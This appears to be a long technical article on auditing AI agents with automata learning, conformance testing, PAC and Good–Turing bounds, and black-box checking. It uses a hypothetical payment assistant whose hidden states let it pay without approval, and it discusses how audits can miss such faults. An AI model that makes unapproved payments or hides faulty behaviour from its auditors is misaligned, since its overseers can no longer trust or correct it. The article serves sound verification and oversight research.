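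The fault in the payment assistant is also a chain. It takes five inputs from the waiting state to reach the state in which the assistant pays without approval, and every output is correct until then. Each input leads to one extra state, so the chain has five extra states and a length of five. Assuming closeness therefore has no advantage over limiting the number of extra states. A similar fault with seven more states would need k = 12 under either assumption, which means more than four million tests for the payment assistant.

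It is also uncertain how widely the measurements apply. All 261 models came from black-box learning, so Vaandrager and colleagues cannot be sure that the models describe the implementations correctly. Such errors would probably favour their hypothesis, because a learner is likely to miss remote states. They also say that k = 3 may not suit other protocols and certainly does not carry over automatically to other applications. One counterexample comes from industrial control software, where an early choice can restrict a component's behaviour much later. An agent that treats customers differently depending on something they said at the start of a conversation has the same property.

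Even without a justified value of *k*, passing the suite shows that the target either is equivalent to the model or has a state more than *k* inputs away from every state that the cover reaches. This assumes repeatable answers and a reliable reset. After the payment assistant passes the 728 tests for *k* = 4, an auditor can rule out any fault if all the assistant's states lie within four inputs of idle or waiting. Each suite contains the suites for smaller *k*, so an auditor who plans for *k* = 5 and runs out of time keeps the guarantee for the largest *k* whose suite was completed.

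### What would support closeness for an agent?

The best support for the closeness assumption would come from a known limit on the agent's memory. Suppose the agent's output depends only on the current input and the *k* inputs before it. Then after any session, a fresh copy given only the last *k* inputs will behave just as the original does from that point on. Every state is therefore equivalent to one within *k* inputs of the start, so the assumption holds by design. But the agent must not see its own earlier replies or keep notes, because either could preserve information from older inputs.

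A deployer can also limit memory from the outside by starting a fresh session after a fixed number of inputs. With ten possible inputs and four inputs per session, there are 10,000 possible full sessions. At ten seconds each, the auditor can try them all in 28 hours and needs no assumption about hidden states. This works only if the restart erases everything, including saved files and any record in the tools the agent uses.

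For agents with longer memory, the evidence has to come from measurements like those on the protocols. Auditors could learn models of comparable agents, or of earlier versions of the same agent, and measure how far the most remote states in those models lie from common scenarios. To reduce the bias towards nearby states, they could include agents with planted faults and fully known state machines. They would also have to keep the mapper fixed. Vaandrager and colleagues note that a mapper with its own memory can add states to the learned model, and that some of the long chains in the DTLS client may have come from the mapper.

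The choice of scenarios also affects how many tests are needed. The state cover for the payment assistant used *request* to reach waiting, but *request, cancel, request* reaches the same state of the model. In the faulty assistant, this longer sequence leads to waiting-1, which is closer to the fault. If the cover uses it instead, k = 3 is enough to find the fault, and the number of tests falls from 2,186 to 242. An auditor cannot know in advance which longer sequence will help, but records of real sessions could show that customers often cancel and try again.

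## What does random testing guarantee when no limit is known?

An auditor who cannot justify any limit on the number of hidden states in the target can draw test sequences at random and rely on a statistical guarantee instead. Angluin proposed replacing the equivalence query with random samples and calculated how many samples a PAC guarantee with error rate ε and failure probability δ requires.

### How many tests each round needs

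*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) explains the idea with a large shipment of goods. An inspector picks *N* items at random and accepts the shipment if all of them are good. If more than a share ε of the goods is defective, each pick is good with a probability below 1 − ε, so all *N* are good with a probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). To keep the chance of accepting such a shipment below δ, it is enough to pick (1/ε) ln(1/δ) items, or 461 if ε and δ are both 0.01.

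For a learner, a defect is a sequence on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. The learner needs more than one inspection, because every counterexample leads to a new hypothesis. With 461 tests each time, every round could add one percentage point to the chance of accepting a bad model, and 20 rounds could bring it to 20 per cent. Angluin therefore makes each round stricter than the last. At the *i*-th equivalence query, the tester draws

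(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

independent sequences, rounded up, and accepts the hypothesis if none of them reveals a disagreement. Putting this number into e^(−εN) gives δ/2^i. The chance of accepting a bad model is thus at most δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and δ/8 in the third. These chances add up to no more than δ, however many rounds there are.

The proof does not use the number of states, so the auditor does not need to know it. In each round, only new tests count towards the required number, because the learner has already used the old ones to build its hypothesis.

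Angluin's formula is still in use. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) applies it to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. But the formula requires more tests than necessary when there are many rounds. *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* (Yarullin and Obiedkov, 2020) proves that the failure chances can follow any schedule that adds up to at most δ, and suggests δ/(i(i + 1)) for round i, which gives δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on. The table compares the two schedules for ε = δ = 0.01.

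| Round | Tests with δ/2^i | Tests with δ/(i(i + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 530 |
| 2 | 600 | 640 |
| 5 | 808 | 801 |
| 10 | 1,154 | 931 |
| 20 | 1,847 | 1,065 |
| 100 | 7,392 | 1,383 |

Yarullin and Obiedkov tested both schedules on 80 artificial data sets, learning logical rules rather than automata. The new schedule cut the average number of queries from about 91,000 to 44,000. They also proved that no other schedule can make the total grow more slowly with the number of rounds, apart from a constant factor.

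### What an accepted model may still get wrong

Suppose the auditor of the faulty payment assistant sets ε = δ = 0.01 and draws sequences of seven inputs, all equally likely. The learner proposes the two-state model, which is wrong on one of the 2,187 possible sequences. The 530 tests in the first round have a 21.5 per cent chance of including that sequence. The other 78.5 per cent of the time, the auditor accepts the two-state model, although the assistant sometimes pays without approval.

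This outcome is consistent with the guarantee, because δ limits only the chance of accepting a model whose error exceeds ε, and this model's error is far below one per cent. The auditor would have to set ε just below 1 in 2,187 to rule out this fault, and the first round would then take 11,588 tests. Trying each of the 2,187 sequences once would take fewer tests and would be certain to find the fault.

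PAC learning is fast because it allows such misses. An exact learner can need exponentially many queries to learn one of the machines that accept a single secret string, but Angluin shows that the number of random samples a PAC learner needs grows only in proportion to the string's length. Either the samples contain the secret string, or it is so rare that the learner can guess a different one and still keep its error within ε.

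A PAC guarantee for the model can also support a claim about the agent's safety. Suppose the auditor searches the accepted model and finds no unapproved payment. The agent then disagrees with the model whenever it pays without approval, so at most a share ε of the sequences can lead to such a payment. Chen and colleagues use this argument to certify programs. The auditor can check a single property chosen in advance without a model, since 461 runs without an unapproved payment support the same one per cent limit. With a model, the auditor can also check any property thought of later without running more tests.

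The share ε counts sequences regardless of how serious each error is. The permitted one per cent could be harmless repeated questions or payments that nobody approved. If a million sessions followed the uniform distribution, the faulty assistant would make about 457 unapproved payments, which at 300 euros each would cost about 137,000 euros. An auditor can set a stricter limit for the worst outcomes, but that requires more tests. Limiting unapproved payments to one session in 100,000 takes 460,518 runs without a failure, or 53 days at ten seconds per run.

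### Choosing the test distribution

The tester has to decide how long the random sequences should be. Muškardin describes two common methods, picking a length between a minimum and a maximum or stopping with a fixed probability after each input. With the payment assistant, a random sequence of 50 inputs gives a customer many opportunities to cancel three requests in a row, and about 11 per cent of these sequences trigger the unapproved payment. An auditor needs 41 of them for a 99 per cent chance of finding the fault, compared with about 10,070 sequences of seven inputs.

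Longer sequences help little when the trigger is extremely unlikely at every step. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that behaves differently only when two 64-bit integers are both zero, which has a probability of 2^(−128) if the values are uniformly random. They therefore generate tests with a tool that analyses the program to find inputs that would make it take a different branch. An auditor with only black-box access cannot do this. Using the tool also changes the guarantee to a bound on the tool's own results. With the chosen confidence, the probability that another run with the same settings would find an error is below ε.

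A black-box tester can instead use the hypothesis to guide random tests. The random W-method, for instance, replaces the exhaustive middle part of the W-method's tests with random inputs. Muškardin recommends such methods for finding counterexamples. But if the auditor bases a PAC guarantee on these tests, ε is a share of artificial sequences that customers may rarely produce.

The learner's own queries cannot replace the random sample. Da Silva and Yovine make this point about extra queries that check how a network handles malformed inputs. An accepted malformed input proves that the network deviates from the assumed grammar, but if the network accepts none, no PAC bound follows, because the learner's progress determined which inputs were tried. A bound would require a separate sample from a fixed distribution.

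### When use differs from the tests

Suppose each session with the payment assistant has ten requests, and the customer approves or cancels each one independently of the others. The fault causes an unapproved payment in about 0.08 per cent of sessions if customers cancel one request in 20, and in 46 per cent if they cancel half.

An auditor who samples sessions from the first group and sets ε = δ = 0.01 will accept the two-state model about 64 per cent of the time. The certificate is correct for that group, but the second group will encounter unapproved payments in 46 per cent of its sessions. The chance of finding a trigger depends on how often it occurs in tests, here 0.08 per cent of sessions, while the harm depends on how often it occurs in use.

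To transfer a certificate from one distribution to another, the auditor has to know how much the two differ. If no session is more than *c* times as likely in use as in the tests, the error rate in use is at most *c*ε. In this example, a session of ten cancellations is ten billion times as likely in the second group, so *c* is at least ten billion and the bound is useless.

The auditor can also use the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of sessions. The error rate rises by at most this distance. If the distance is 5 per cent and ε is 1 per cent, the error rate in use is at most 6 per cent. Records of real sessions can help estimate the distance, but the estimate becomes outdated when customers change their habits.

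### Testing for many environments at once

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) studies how many tests are necessary when a model has to work in *m* environments. Each environment is a distribution of inputs, such as the sessions of one group of customers. The evaluator knows these distributions and wants to estimate the model's error rate in every one to within a chosen margin. This takes more tests than a PAC check, which only has to confirm that disagreements are rare. The number of tests grows with 1/margin² instead of 1/ε.

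Without further assumptions, the evaluator needs at least on the order of *m*/margin² tests. In the proof, each environment has a single input that occurs in no other environment, and the model's error rate on that input is randomly set slightly above or below one half. Distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of 1/margin² tests. Tests in one environment give no information about the others, so the evaluator has to repeat this work *m* times. Estimating only the error rate of the worst environment is no easier.

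Fewer tests are enough if the environments overlap. The evaluator draws all tests from one shared distribution and reuses the results for every environment, giving more weight to inputs that are more common there. This works well if no environment relies heavily on inputs that the shared distribution rarely produces. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a number *V*, the *χ²-radius*, which is small when one distribution can cover all the environments well. The required number of tests is then at most on the order of

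(1 + *V*) × log(m/δ) / margin².

When the environments have completely separate inputs, as in the proof, *V* is m − 1 and sharing tests between environments doesn't help. If each environment uses half of a common set of inputs, with equal probabilities, *V* is at most 1. For δ = 0.01, increasing the number of environments from 50 to 5,000 then raises the bound on the number of tests by only about 54 per cent. With separate inputs, the same increase makes the minimum number of tests 100 times as large.

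The method can even cover infinitely many environments. Wu and colleagues consider sequences of independent yes-or-no choices in which the probability of "yes" is unknown. The sessions of ten requests fit this description if "yes" means a cancellation. Testers can use one set of tests to estimate the assistant's error rate for every possible cancellation rate, and the number of tests grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests. But the guarantee covers only customers who decide independently each time, so it excludes someone who cancels three times in a row because the first attempt went wrong.

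Rules without exceptions, such as never paying without approval, are much harder to certify. Wu and colleagues consider a model that either is always correct or fails on one block of consecutive inputs at an unknown position. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, and even 270 million tests could not reliably distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails on 1,001 of them. Requiring the model to be simple does not help, because a very small circuit can check whether an input lies within the block.

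Other kinds of structure do help, such as knowing that any faulty model must fail on half of all inputs. Seven random tests will then expose a faulty model with more than 99 per cent probability. Wu and colleagues give a class of simple functions with this property, but an auditor would need a reason to believe that an agent has it too.

### Estimating the chance of something new

An auditor can also estimate the probability that the next run will show a behaviour not seen in earlier runs. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Alan Turing developed it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing by treating the discovery of new behaviours like the discovery of new species in ecology.

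Suppose that in 1,000 runs of an agent, 12 behaviours appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is then 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent. This is because exactly 12 runs show a behaviour that is absent from the other 999, so each of them would have shown something new if it had come last.

Böhme tested a widely used image library with a *fuzzer*, a program that automatically generates large numbers of test inputs. A behaviour was the path that an input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, so any input that could cause one had to take a path not yet seen. The chance of a new path was therefore an upper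 limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

This argument works only if the auditor's categories separate failures from normal behaviour. If the auditor of the payment assistant records only how many payments each run contains, an unapproved payment is counted like any other. If the auditor already knows which failure to look for, counting failures directly gives a better result. A thousand runs without a failure support a limit of 0.46 per cent on the failure rate, at 99 per cent confidence. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for behaviours that nobody thought to check for.

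The figure of 1.2 per cent is also uncertain. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error is below 1/*N*, which for 1,000 runs allows a typical error of up to 3.2 percentage points. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adds (1 + √2)√(ln(4/δ)/*N*) to the estimate to give an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 17 per cent. Reducing the added margin to one percentage point would take about 255,000 runs.

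That limit also requires the auditor to fix the number of runs in advance. If the auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, the stated confidence no longer holds. The paper therefore develops a limit that holds no matter when the auditor stops. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach from situations that never occurred in the data to those that occurred too rarely to show whether a system handles them reliably.

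### What the estimate assumes

The theory behind the Good–Turing estimate requires independent runs from a fixed distribution. Böhme's fuzzer violated this condition because it generated new inputs from earlier successful ones. In experiments with six programs, which took about eight months of computing time, the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued. The estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares this limitation to that of a light trap, which cannot catch insects that do not respond to light.

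The estimate also does not limit the *number* of unseen behaviours. A probability of 1.2 per cent could belong to one behaviour or to 12,000 behaviours that each occur once in a million runs. Ecologists use a formula called Chao1 to estimate the minimum number of unseen species from the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. If the agent showed 12 behaviours once and four behaviours twice, the formula would give at least 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 unseen behaviours. Böhme explains that the data usually support only such a minimum, because extremely rare species leave no trace in the sample.

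Even a complete count of behaviours would not give the number of states. If an auditor tries 1,000 random codes on the eight-digit combination lock, the result will almost certainly be "locked" every time. No behaviour then occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of seeing a new behaviour on the next try is zero. This is very close to the true probability of one in 100 million, but the auditor has seen evidence of only one of the lock's eight states. The estimate therefore cannot supply the limit *k* that the W-method needs.

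## How often do practical checks miss differences in ordinary software?

Complete test suites quickly become too large to run, and a PAC guarantee allows rare faults. Most practitioners therefore search for counterexamples with faster methods and stop when time runs out. Benchmarks on network protocols and machine controllers show how well this works, because the experimenters already know the correct model and can compare the learned one with it.

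### Faster searches and what they give up

| Check | How it chooses tests | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Independent random input sequences | Certainty about rare sequences; a PAC guarantee remains if the tester draws enough new ones each round |
| Random walk | One random input after another, with occasional resets | The same, and without resets also the PAC guarantee, because the tests are not independent |
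| Transition coverage | Sequences that together take every transition of the hypothesis | Any systematic check of where the transitions lead |
| Randomised W-method | A sequence from the state cover, a random middle part, then a characterising sequence | Completeness for a chosen *k* |
| Suites shaped by expected faults | Only tests that could reveal faults the tester considers plausible | Detection of all other faults |

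Transition coverage can miss even simple faults. In the two-state payment model, a single run covers all six transitions: *approve, cancel, request, request, approve, request, cancel*. Suppose the real assistant ignores cancellations and still pays if someone approves a cancelled request. It gives the expected output on all seven inputs, because the run ends without checking the state after the last *cancel*. The faulty assistant has no extra states, and the smallest W-method suite finds the fault with *request, cancel, approve*.

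The randomised W-method helps most when states are hard to reach. Suppose a lock stays open after the correct eight-digit code, but gives a wrong output if two particular digits follow. A random ten-digit sequence has a one in ten billion chance of being the code followed by those two digits. If the learner already knows the code, the tester can start from a random one of the model's nine states and enter two random digits, which has a one in 900 chance of triggering the wrong output.

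The number of tests needed also depends on the length of the middle part. If the tester ends it with a fixed probability after each input, and it averages ten inputs, then on average one test in 69 triggers the faulty payment assistant's unapproved payment. In that case, 316 tests find the payment with 99 per cent probability, compared with 1,215 runs for the complete suite for k = 5. If the middle part averages only two inputs, the tester needs about 10,200 tests for the same probability.

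In their 2024 work on small test suites, Kruger and colleagues report that randomised suites often find counterexamples faster than complete ones. But without extra bookkeeping, the tester cannot tell whether the random tests include a complete suite for some *k*, and they are certain to include one only in the limit. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), which introduced the L# algorithm, uses a random tester of this kind and notes that the tester only approximates the equivalence query.

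### How often the final model is wrong

Kruger and colleagues tried a standard randomised test suite on 23 models of components from ASML's lithography machines, which are used to make chips. The models have 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs. The researchers ran the learner 50 times on each model, with a budget of 100 million inputs per run. For 20 of the 23 models, more than a fifth of the runs used up this budget without reaching the correct model. At one input per second, 100 million inputs would take more than three years.

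Their own method mixes the standard suite with three smaller ones. One is the suite that leaves out inputs that seem to lead nowhere new, such as the coffee machine's tea button. Another is designed for systems where some inputs matter only at certain stages. For example, a login command may have no effect after login. The third is designed for systems where some inputs belong together, such as a user name and a password. The tester picks a suite at random one time in five and otherwise favours those that have succeeded before. With this mixture, the learner reached the correct model in at least 80 per cent of runs for 12 of the 23 models. The improvement was slight on 38 protocol models with 15 to 133 states. Because the mixture includes the standard suite, a wrong assumption about the inputs delays finding a counterexample but does not rule it out.

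Leaving out tests is riskier. In work on error-aware learning, Kruger and colleagues (2026) study systems in which every output after an error is also an error, as when a server has closed the connection. They prove that a test suite for such a system is still complete if each test ends at the first predicted error. A tester that also knows in advance which input sequences cause errors can skip them. On an ASML model with 115 states, a learner with full knowledge of the errors needed an average of 8,368 inputs and resets. Standard L# had found only 27 states when it used up its budget of one million inputs and resets.

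The result depends on knowing correctly which sequences cause errors. In one experiment, researchers inferred this from 10,000 random logs for each of 18 implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The learner skipped sequences it expected to cause errors, but some of them did not. In 87 per cent of the runs, it finished with a wrong model and gave no warning. An auditor who ended every test at the agent's first refusal would be making a similar assumption, and would miss an agent that refuses once and complies when asked again.

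Complete suites can also find faults that their theorems do not cover. *Experimental Evaluation of a Novel Equivalence Class Partition Testing Strategy*, by Hübner, Huang and Peleska, studies a complete method for systems with infinitely many possible inputs. Vaandrager and Melse describe related experiments in which the same group automatically inserted faults into implementations of a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W-method and the Wp-method were significantly better at finding the faults than conventional random testing, even for faults outside the assumed domain. Nobody has yet checked how many of those faults lie within a few inputs of known states, where the closeness assumption would cover them.

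A second, unrelated search can help show whether the first one stopped too early. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) compared conformance testing with a fuzzer on programs from the RERS challenge, a competition for verification tools. On the problems about the order of events, the fuzzer independently confirmed the results of learning.

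### Searching every hypothesis for violations

An auditor often cares more about a few rules than about an exact model. Black-box checking searches the learned model for violations of those rules and replays them on the target. In the original version, which Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed in 1999, a search program called a *model checker* examines every hypothesis, including early and incomplete ones. The tester looks for a counterexample only when the current hypothesis satisfies every rule. If the tester finds none, the procedure ends and reports no violation.

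Suppose the payment assistant has a fourth input, *freeze*, after which it must not pay. After *freeze*, it responds to any one input as it does when idle, so L* treats the two as the same state. The hypothesis therefore predicts a payment after *freeze, request, approve*, although the learner has never run that sequence. The model checker finds this predicted violation, and the auditor replays the sequence on the assistant. If the assistant pays, *freeze* doesn't work. Otherwise, the hypothesis was missing a state, and the learner has discovered this with one query.

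*Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) describes a way to get more counterexamples from the model checker by also giving it stricter rules than necessary, such as a shorter deadline. If the model breaks a stricter rule but the target does not, the model is wrong, and the learner can correct it without a round of conformance testing. This made black-box checking of a simulated automatic car transmission up to 66 per cent faster.

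### How quickly black-box checking finds violations

Most users of these methods run the model checker only once, on the final model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) measured what users lose by waiting until then. The results below come from an updated version, *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026), which the researchers presented at the software engineering conference ASE in October 2026. Its main figures differ only slightly from those in the 2025 version.

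The study covers 77 models of Bluetooth devices, SSH servers, ASML controllers, and clients and servers for the security protocol DTLS. Each model comes with *safety* rules, which say that something must never happen, so a finite run can prove a violation. A rule that the assistant must eventually answer every request can't be proved broken this way, because the answer could still come later. The 1999 method covered such rules too, but it needed a known limit on the number of states.

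The targets violated 310 rules in total, counting each rule separately for each model. Pellen and colleagues ran black-box checking 50 times with different random choices, using a randomised tester to look for counterexamples. The table compares black-box checking with learning the full model first, for systems the learner could learn completely.

| Average number of queries | Black-box checking | Full model first |
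|---|---|---|
| To find a violation (118 violations) | 4,047 | 251,733 |
| To finish, on systems that obey at least one rule (43 systems) | 120,833 | 121,945 |

At ten seconds per query, finding a violation would take about 11 hours instead of 29 days. Black-box checking needed an average of 3 per cent of the queries across the 118 violations, and it never needed more than 53 per cent. But it saved almost no queries when it had to continue until the model was complete, as it must for any rule that the system obeys.

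Black-box checking rarely needed a complete model to find a violation. When it found one, its hypothesis had 17 states on average, compared with 210 for the target system. One ASML controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 rules. Of the 304 violations that black-box checking found at least once, 186 were in systems that the learner could not learn completely.

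An average run found 278 of the 310 violations, missing about one in ten. Every miss was in an ASML controller. The average run found about 150 of the 182 violations in those controllers, and the 50 runs together found all but six. An auditor can therefore find many of the violations that a single run misses by repeating the search with different random choices.

The researchers also checked every query against the rules as it ran, including the learner's own queries. This revealed no additional violations, but it reduced the number of queries needed to find each violation by about a fifth on average.

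On a subset of 48 violations, the researchers compared black-box checking with a random tester that worked directly from the rules and remembered which sequences it had tried. Black-box checking found all 48 in every run. The random tester found 32 at least once and only 17 in every run, although it could use ten times as many tests. The choice of violations favoured black-box checking, because the researchers selected ones that it could find with low to moderate effort.

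For the 32 violations that both methods found, the random tester needed 127,137 inputs on average, and black-box checking needed 1,212. The difference in separate runs was smaller, at 1,358 against 216, and the random tester found some easy violations in fewer runs than black-box checking did. Black-box checking therefore has less of an advantage if restarting the agent takes much longer than sending it another message.

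Pellen and colleagues say the random tester struggled because the rules contain little information about how to reach the relevant states. A rule may specify what must follow a certain input, but the target may respond to that input only after several others. The learned model supplies those earlier inputs. Complete suites based on the rules were also ineffective. With up to 200 inputs, the researchers could run them only for *k* up to 2, and they suspect that many faults lie further away.

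### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

A violation that recurs when replayed on the agent proves that the agent broke the rule, provided the mapper translated its actions correctly. This holds even if the learned model is mostly wrong, and it does not depend on the number of hidden states or the quality of the search.

If the search finds no violation, the conclusion depends on the last equivalence check. The procedure Shijubo and colleagues describe treats the model and the target as equivalent if testing finds no difference between them, and then reports that the target obeys the rule. The two-state model of the faulty payment assistant never pays without approval, so the model checker finds no violation. If the tester then runs 100 randomised W-method tests with an average of ten inputs in the middle, there is a 23 per cent chance that all will pass. The auditor would then report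 no violation, although the assistant sometimes pays without approval.

If the last check was a heuristic search that ran until time was up, the auditor can say only that the tests found no violation. A complete suite or a large enough random sample would have let the auditor claim the corresponding guarantee.

The benchmark figures leave out some of the testing this last check requires. Pellen and colleagues had the correct model, so they could stop testing as soon as the hypothesis was equivalent to it. They point out that any number of further tests would have been arbitrary. An auditor does not know when the hypothesis is correct and has to keep testing. In an earlier study of a real SSH implementation, learning took two days, about half of which was spent testing the final hypothesis.

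### What the benchmarks leave out

All 77 targets are deterministic Mealy machines with a fixed list of inputs. The Bluetooth devices average about eight states and the ASML controllers average 433. People wrote the protocol software by hand, while the controllers' code was generated from state machines. The experiments ran on simulated targets and took six days. The researchers estimate that they would have taken decades on the real implementations.

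Like the 261 models used to test the closeness assumption, the protocol models came from earlier automata learning and may lack remote states. If they do, a search can find every violation in the simulation and still miss one in the real software. The learned models of the ASML controllers do not have this problem, because researchers could prove them correct against the original state machines. The controllers are the only systems in which black-box checking missed known violations, but they are also the largest in the study. An automatic procedure produced their rules, so the violations may differ from those that engineers would look for.

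An auditor therefore cannot assume that a search will miss one in ten violations in an agent. To get a more relevant estimate, the auditor could plant known faults in copies of the agent and count how many the search finds with the same budget. Even that estimate would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

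## Does a neural policy meet the assumptions the proofs need?

The simulated protocols and controllers in these benchmarks were Mealy machines, so they met the classical assumptions. They had finitely many states and inputs, their outputs were repeatable, they could be reset to their initial state, and their transition and output rules never changed. Whether a neural policy meets these assumptions depends on what it is and where it runs. Three cases cover most of the range: a small recurrent network on the auditor's own computer, a reinforcement-learning policy in a simulator, and a deployed language-model agent with tools and a memory.

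### Does the agent have finitely many states?

Suppose a payment assistant accepts any number of requests and then makes one payment per approval until no request is open. It has to track how many requests are open. A finite automaton needs a separate state for each possible count, so it can do this only if the count has an upper limit. A recurrent network reads one input at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden values, from each step to the next. If those values have unlimited precision, a single one can hold a count of any size.

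With unlimited precision, a network can do much more than count. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) recounts a construction that stores a whole string of binary digits in one hidden value, as a fraction in base 4. The network can add or remove the first digit with simple arithmetic, and two such values are enough to simulate any computer program. But each stored digit takes up two bits, so a 32-bit value holds at most 16 digits.

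Real networks therefore have finitely many states, though the number can be enormous. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives an upper bound of 2^(db) states for a recurrent network with d hidden values of b bits each. A network with 100 hidden values of 32 bits has at most 2^3200 states, or about 10^963.

The text in a language model's context window serves as its state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) counts the possible windows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are up to 10^500,000 full contexts. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that most of these are gibberish, since only a few words can sensibly follow any text. If ten tokens were plausible at each step, about 10^100,004 contexts would remain. An auditor should be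 wary of relying on the smaller number, because an attacker can send text that no ordinary user would write.

These figures count *possible* states, and the smallest equivalent machine may have far fewer. It has exactly one state for each group of histories that lead to the same outputs under every continuation. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk (2020) sets out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. A network with 2^3200 possible states that follows the two-state payment table is therefore equivalent to a two-state machine. The network may never reach most of its possible states, and many of those it does reach produce the same outputs as one another for the same later inputs.

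The smallest machine can also be too large to test. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, can count even with limited precision. A hidden value in the usual 32-bit format can count up to 16,777,216, after which adding one no longer changes it. An assistant that counts open requests this way has about 16.8 million distinguishable states, and the most remote is about 16.8 million inputs from the start. Assuming that all states lie close to common scenarios would not help.

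A small network can also be equivalent to a very large automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number *n*, but that reject every input shorter than 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 5, the shortest input that such a transformer accepts has more than four billion symbols, and an equivalent automaton needs about as many states. A black-box tester that tried only shorter inputs would see nothing but rejections. The proof uses a simplified transformer that attends to one position at a time, and whether training ever produces such networks is an open question.

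An agent that can write to a memory may have infinitely many states. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of arbitrary length, even if it writes out its reasoning. The same kind of transformer can carry out any computation when it runs in a loop with simple tools and unlimited memory. In each round, it either stops or computes one more step, which a tool writes to memory. A cap on storage makes the number of states finite again, but one gigabyte of memory can have 2^8,000,000,000 different contents.

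### Could an auditor compare a network with an automaton exactly?

Even full access to a network's weights would not generally let an auditor answer the equivalence query. Marzouk and de la Higuera compare recurrent language models, which assign a probability to every string, with probabilistic automata, which do the same with finitely many states. The table also includes a result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about their simplified transformers.

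| Network | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with the common ReLU activation function and unlimited precision | Is it equivalent to a given automaton? | Undecidable |
| The same | Is it equivalent on all strings up to a given length? | EXP-hard |
| Recurrent, with probabilities that sum to one | Does any string's probability differ from the automaton's by more than a margin *c*? | Decidable |
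| The same, including networks with finite precision | Does any string up to a given length differ by more than *c*? | NP-hard |
| Simplified transformer | Is it equivalent to another one? | EXPSPACE-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and EXP-hard problems provably have none. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, EXPSPACE-complete problems take doubly exponential time under standard assumptions.

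The undecidability proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary program, one step per symbol. While the program is running, the network gives "another symbol" and "end of string" a probability of one half each. If the program halts, the network's probabilities change. The network is therefore equivalent to a one-state automaton that always gives one half to each exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, since a distance of zero would mean equivalence.

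The third question in the table is decidable because an algorithm can list strings until those listed make up at least 1 − *c* of the total probability in both models. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most *c* in both, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than *c*. This is a weak test of closeness for an audit. With *c* = 0.001, almost any conversation of 50 words has a probability below *c*, so the two models could disagree completely about such conversations and still count as close.

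Exact equivalence also becomes decidable for recurrent networks with finite precision, because each such network is a finite automaton. But by the n + m − 1 bound for distinguishing two machines, a test that distinguishes the two-state payment model from the network with 100 hidden values may need up to 2^3200 + 1 inputs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) similarly finds that whether a transformer accepts any input at all is undecidable for some expressive classes but decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, although deciding it may take a very large amount of computation.

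A black-box auditor has even less information. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that never wrongly approves a model needs, in the worst case, on the order of one query for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token prompts, and testing them all at one per second would take about 32 million years.

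Agarwal and colleagues propose approximating a one-layer transformer with a *weighted automaton*, whose transitions carry numbers. They first rewrite the attention calculation as a recurrent network that keeps running totals, then fit the automaton to a table of outputs for all pairs of strings up to a chosen length. For strings of up to two tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that table has about 10^20 entries. The rewriting applies to only one position in the text at a time, because the next token brings new attention weights for all earlier tokens and the network cannot continue from its old totals. The construction therefore does not show that a transformer needs only a small memory.

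### When is a language model regular?

*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives an exact condition under which a finite automaton can describe a language model. The learner sees the probability that the model gives to each possible next symbol. The auditor decides when two such sets of probabilities count as the same, for example when each symbol's probability falls into the same interval in both. Two histories are equivalent if the model's next-symbol probabilities still count as the same whenever the same text, or none, is added to both. The model is *regular* if all histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent histories.

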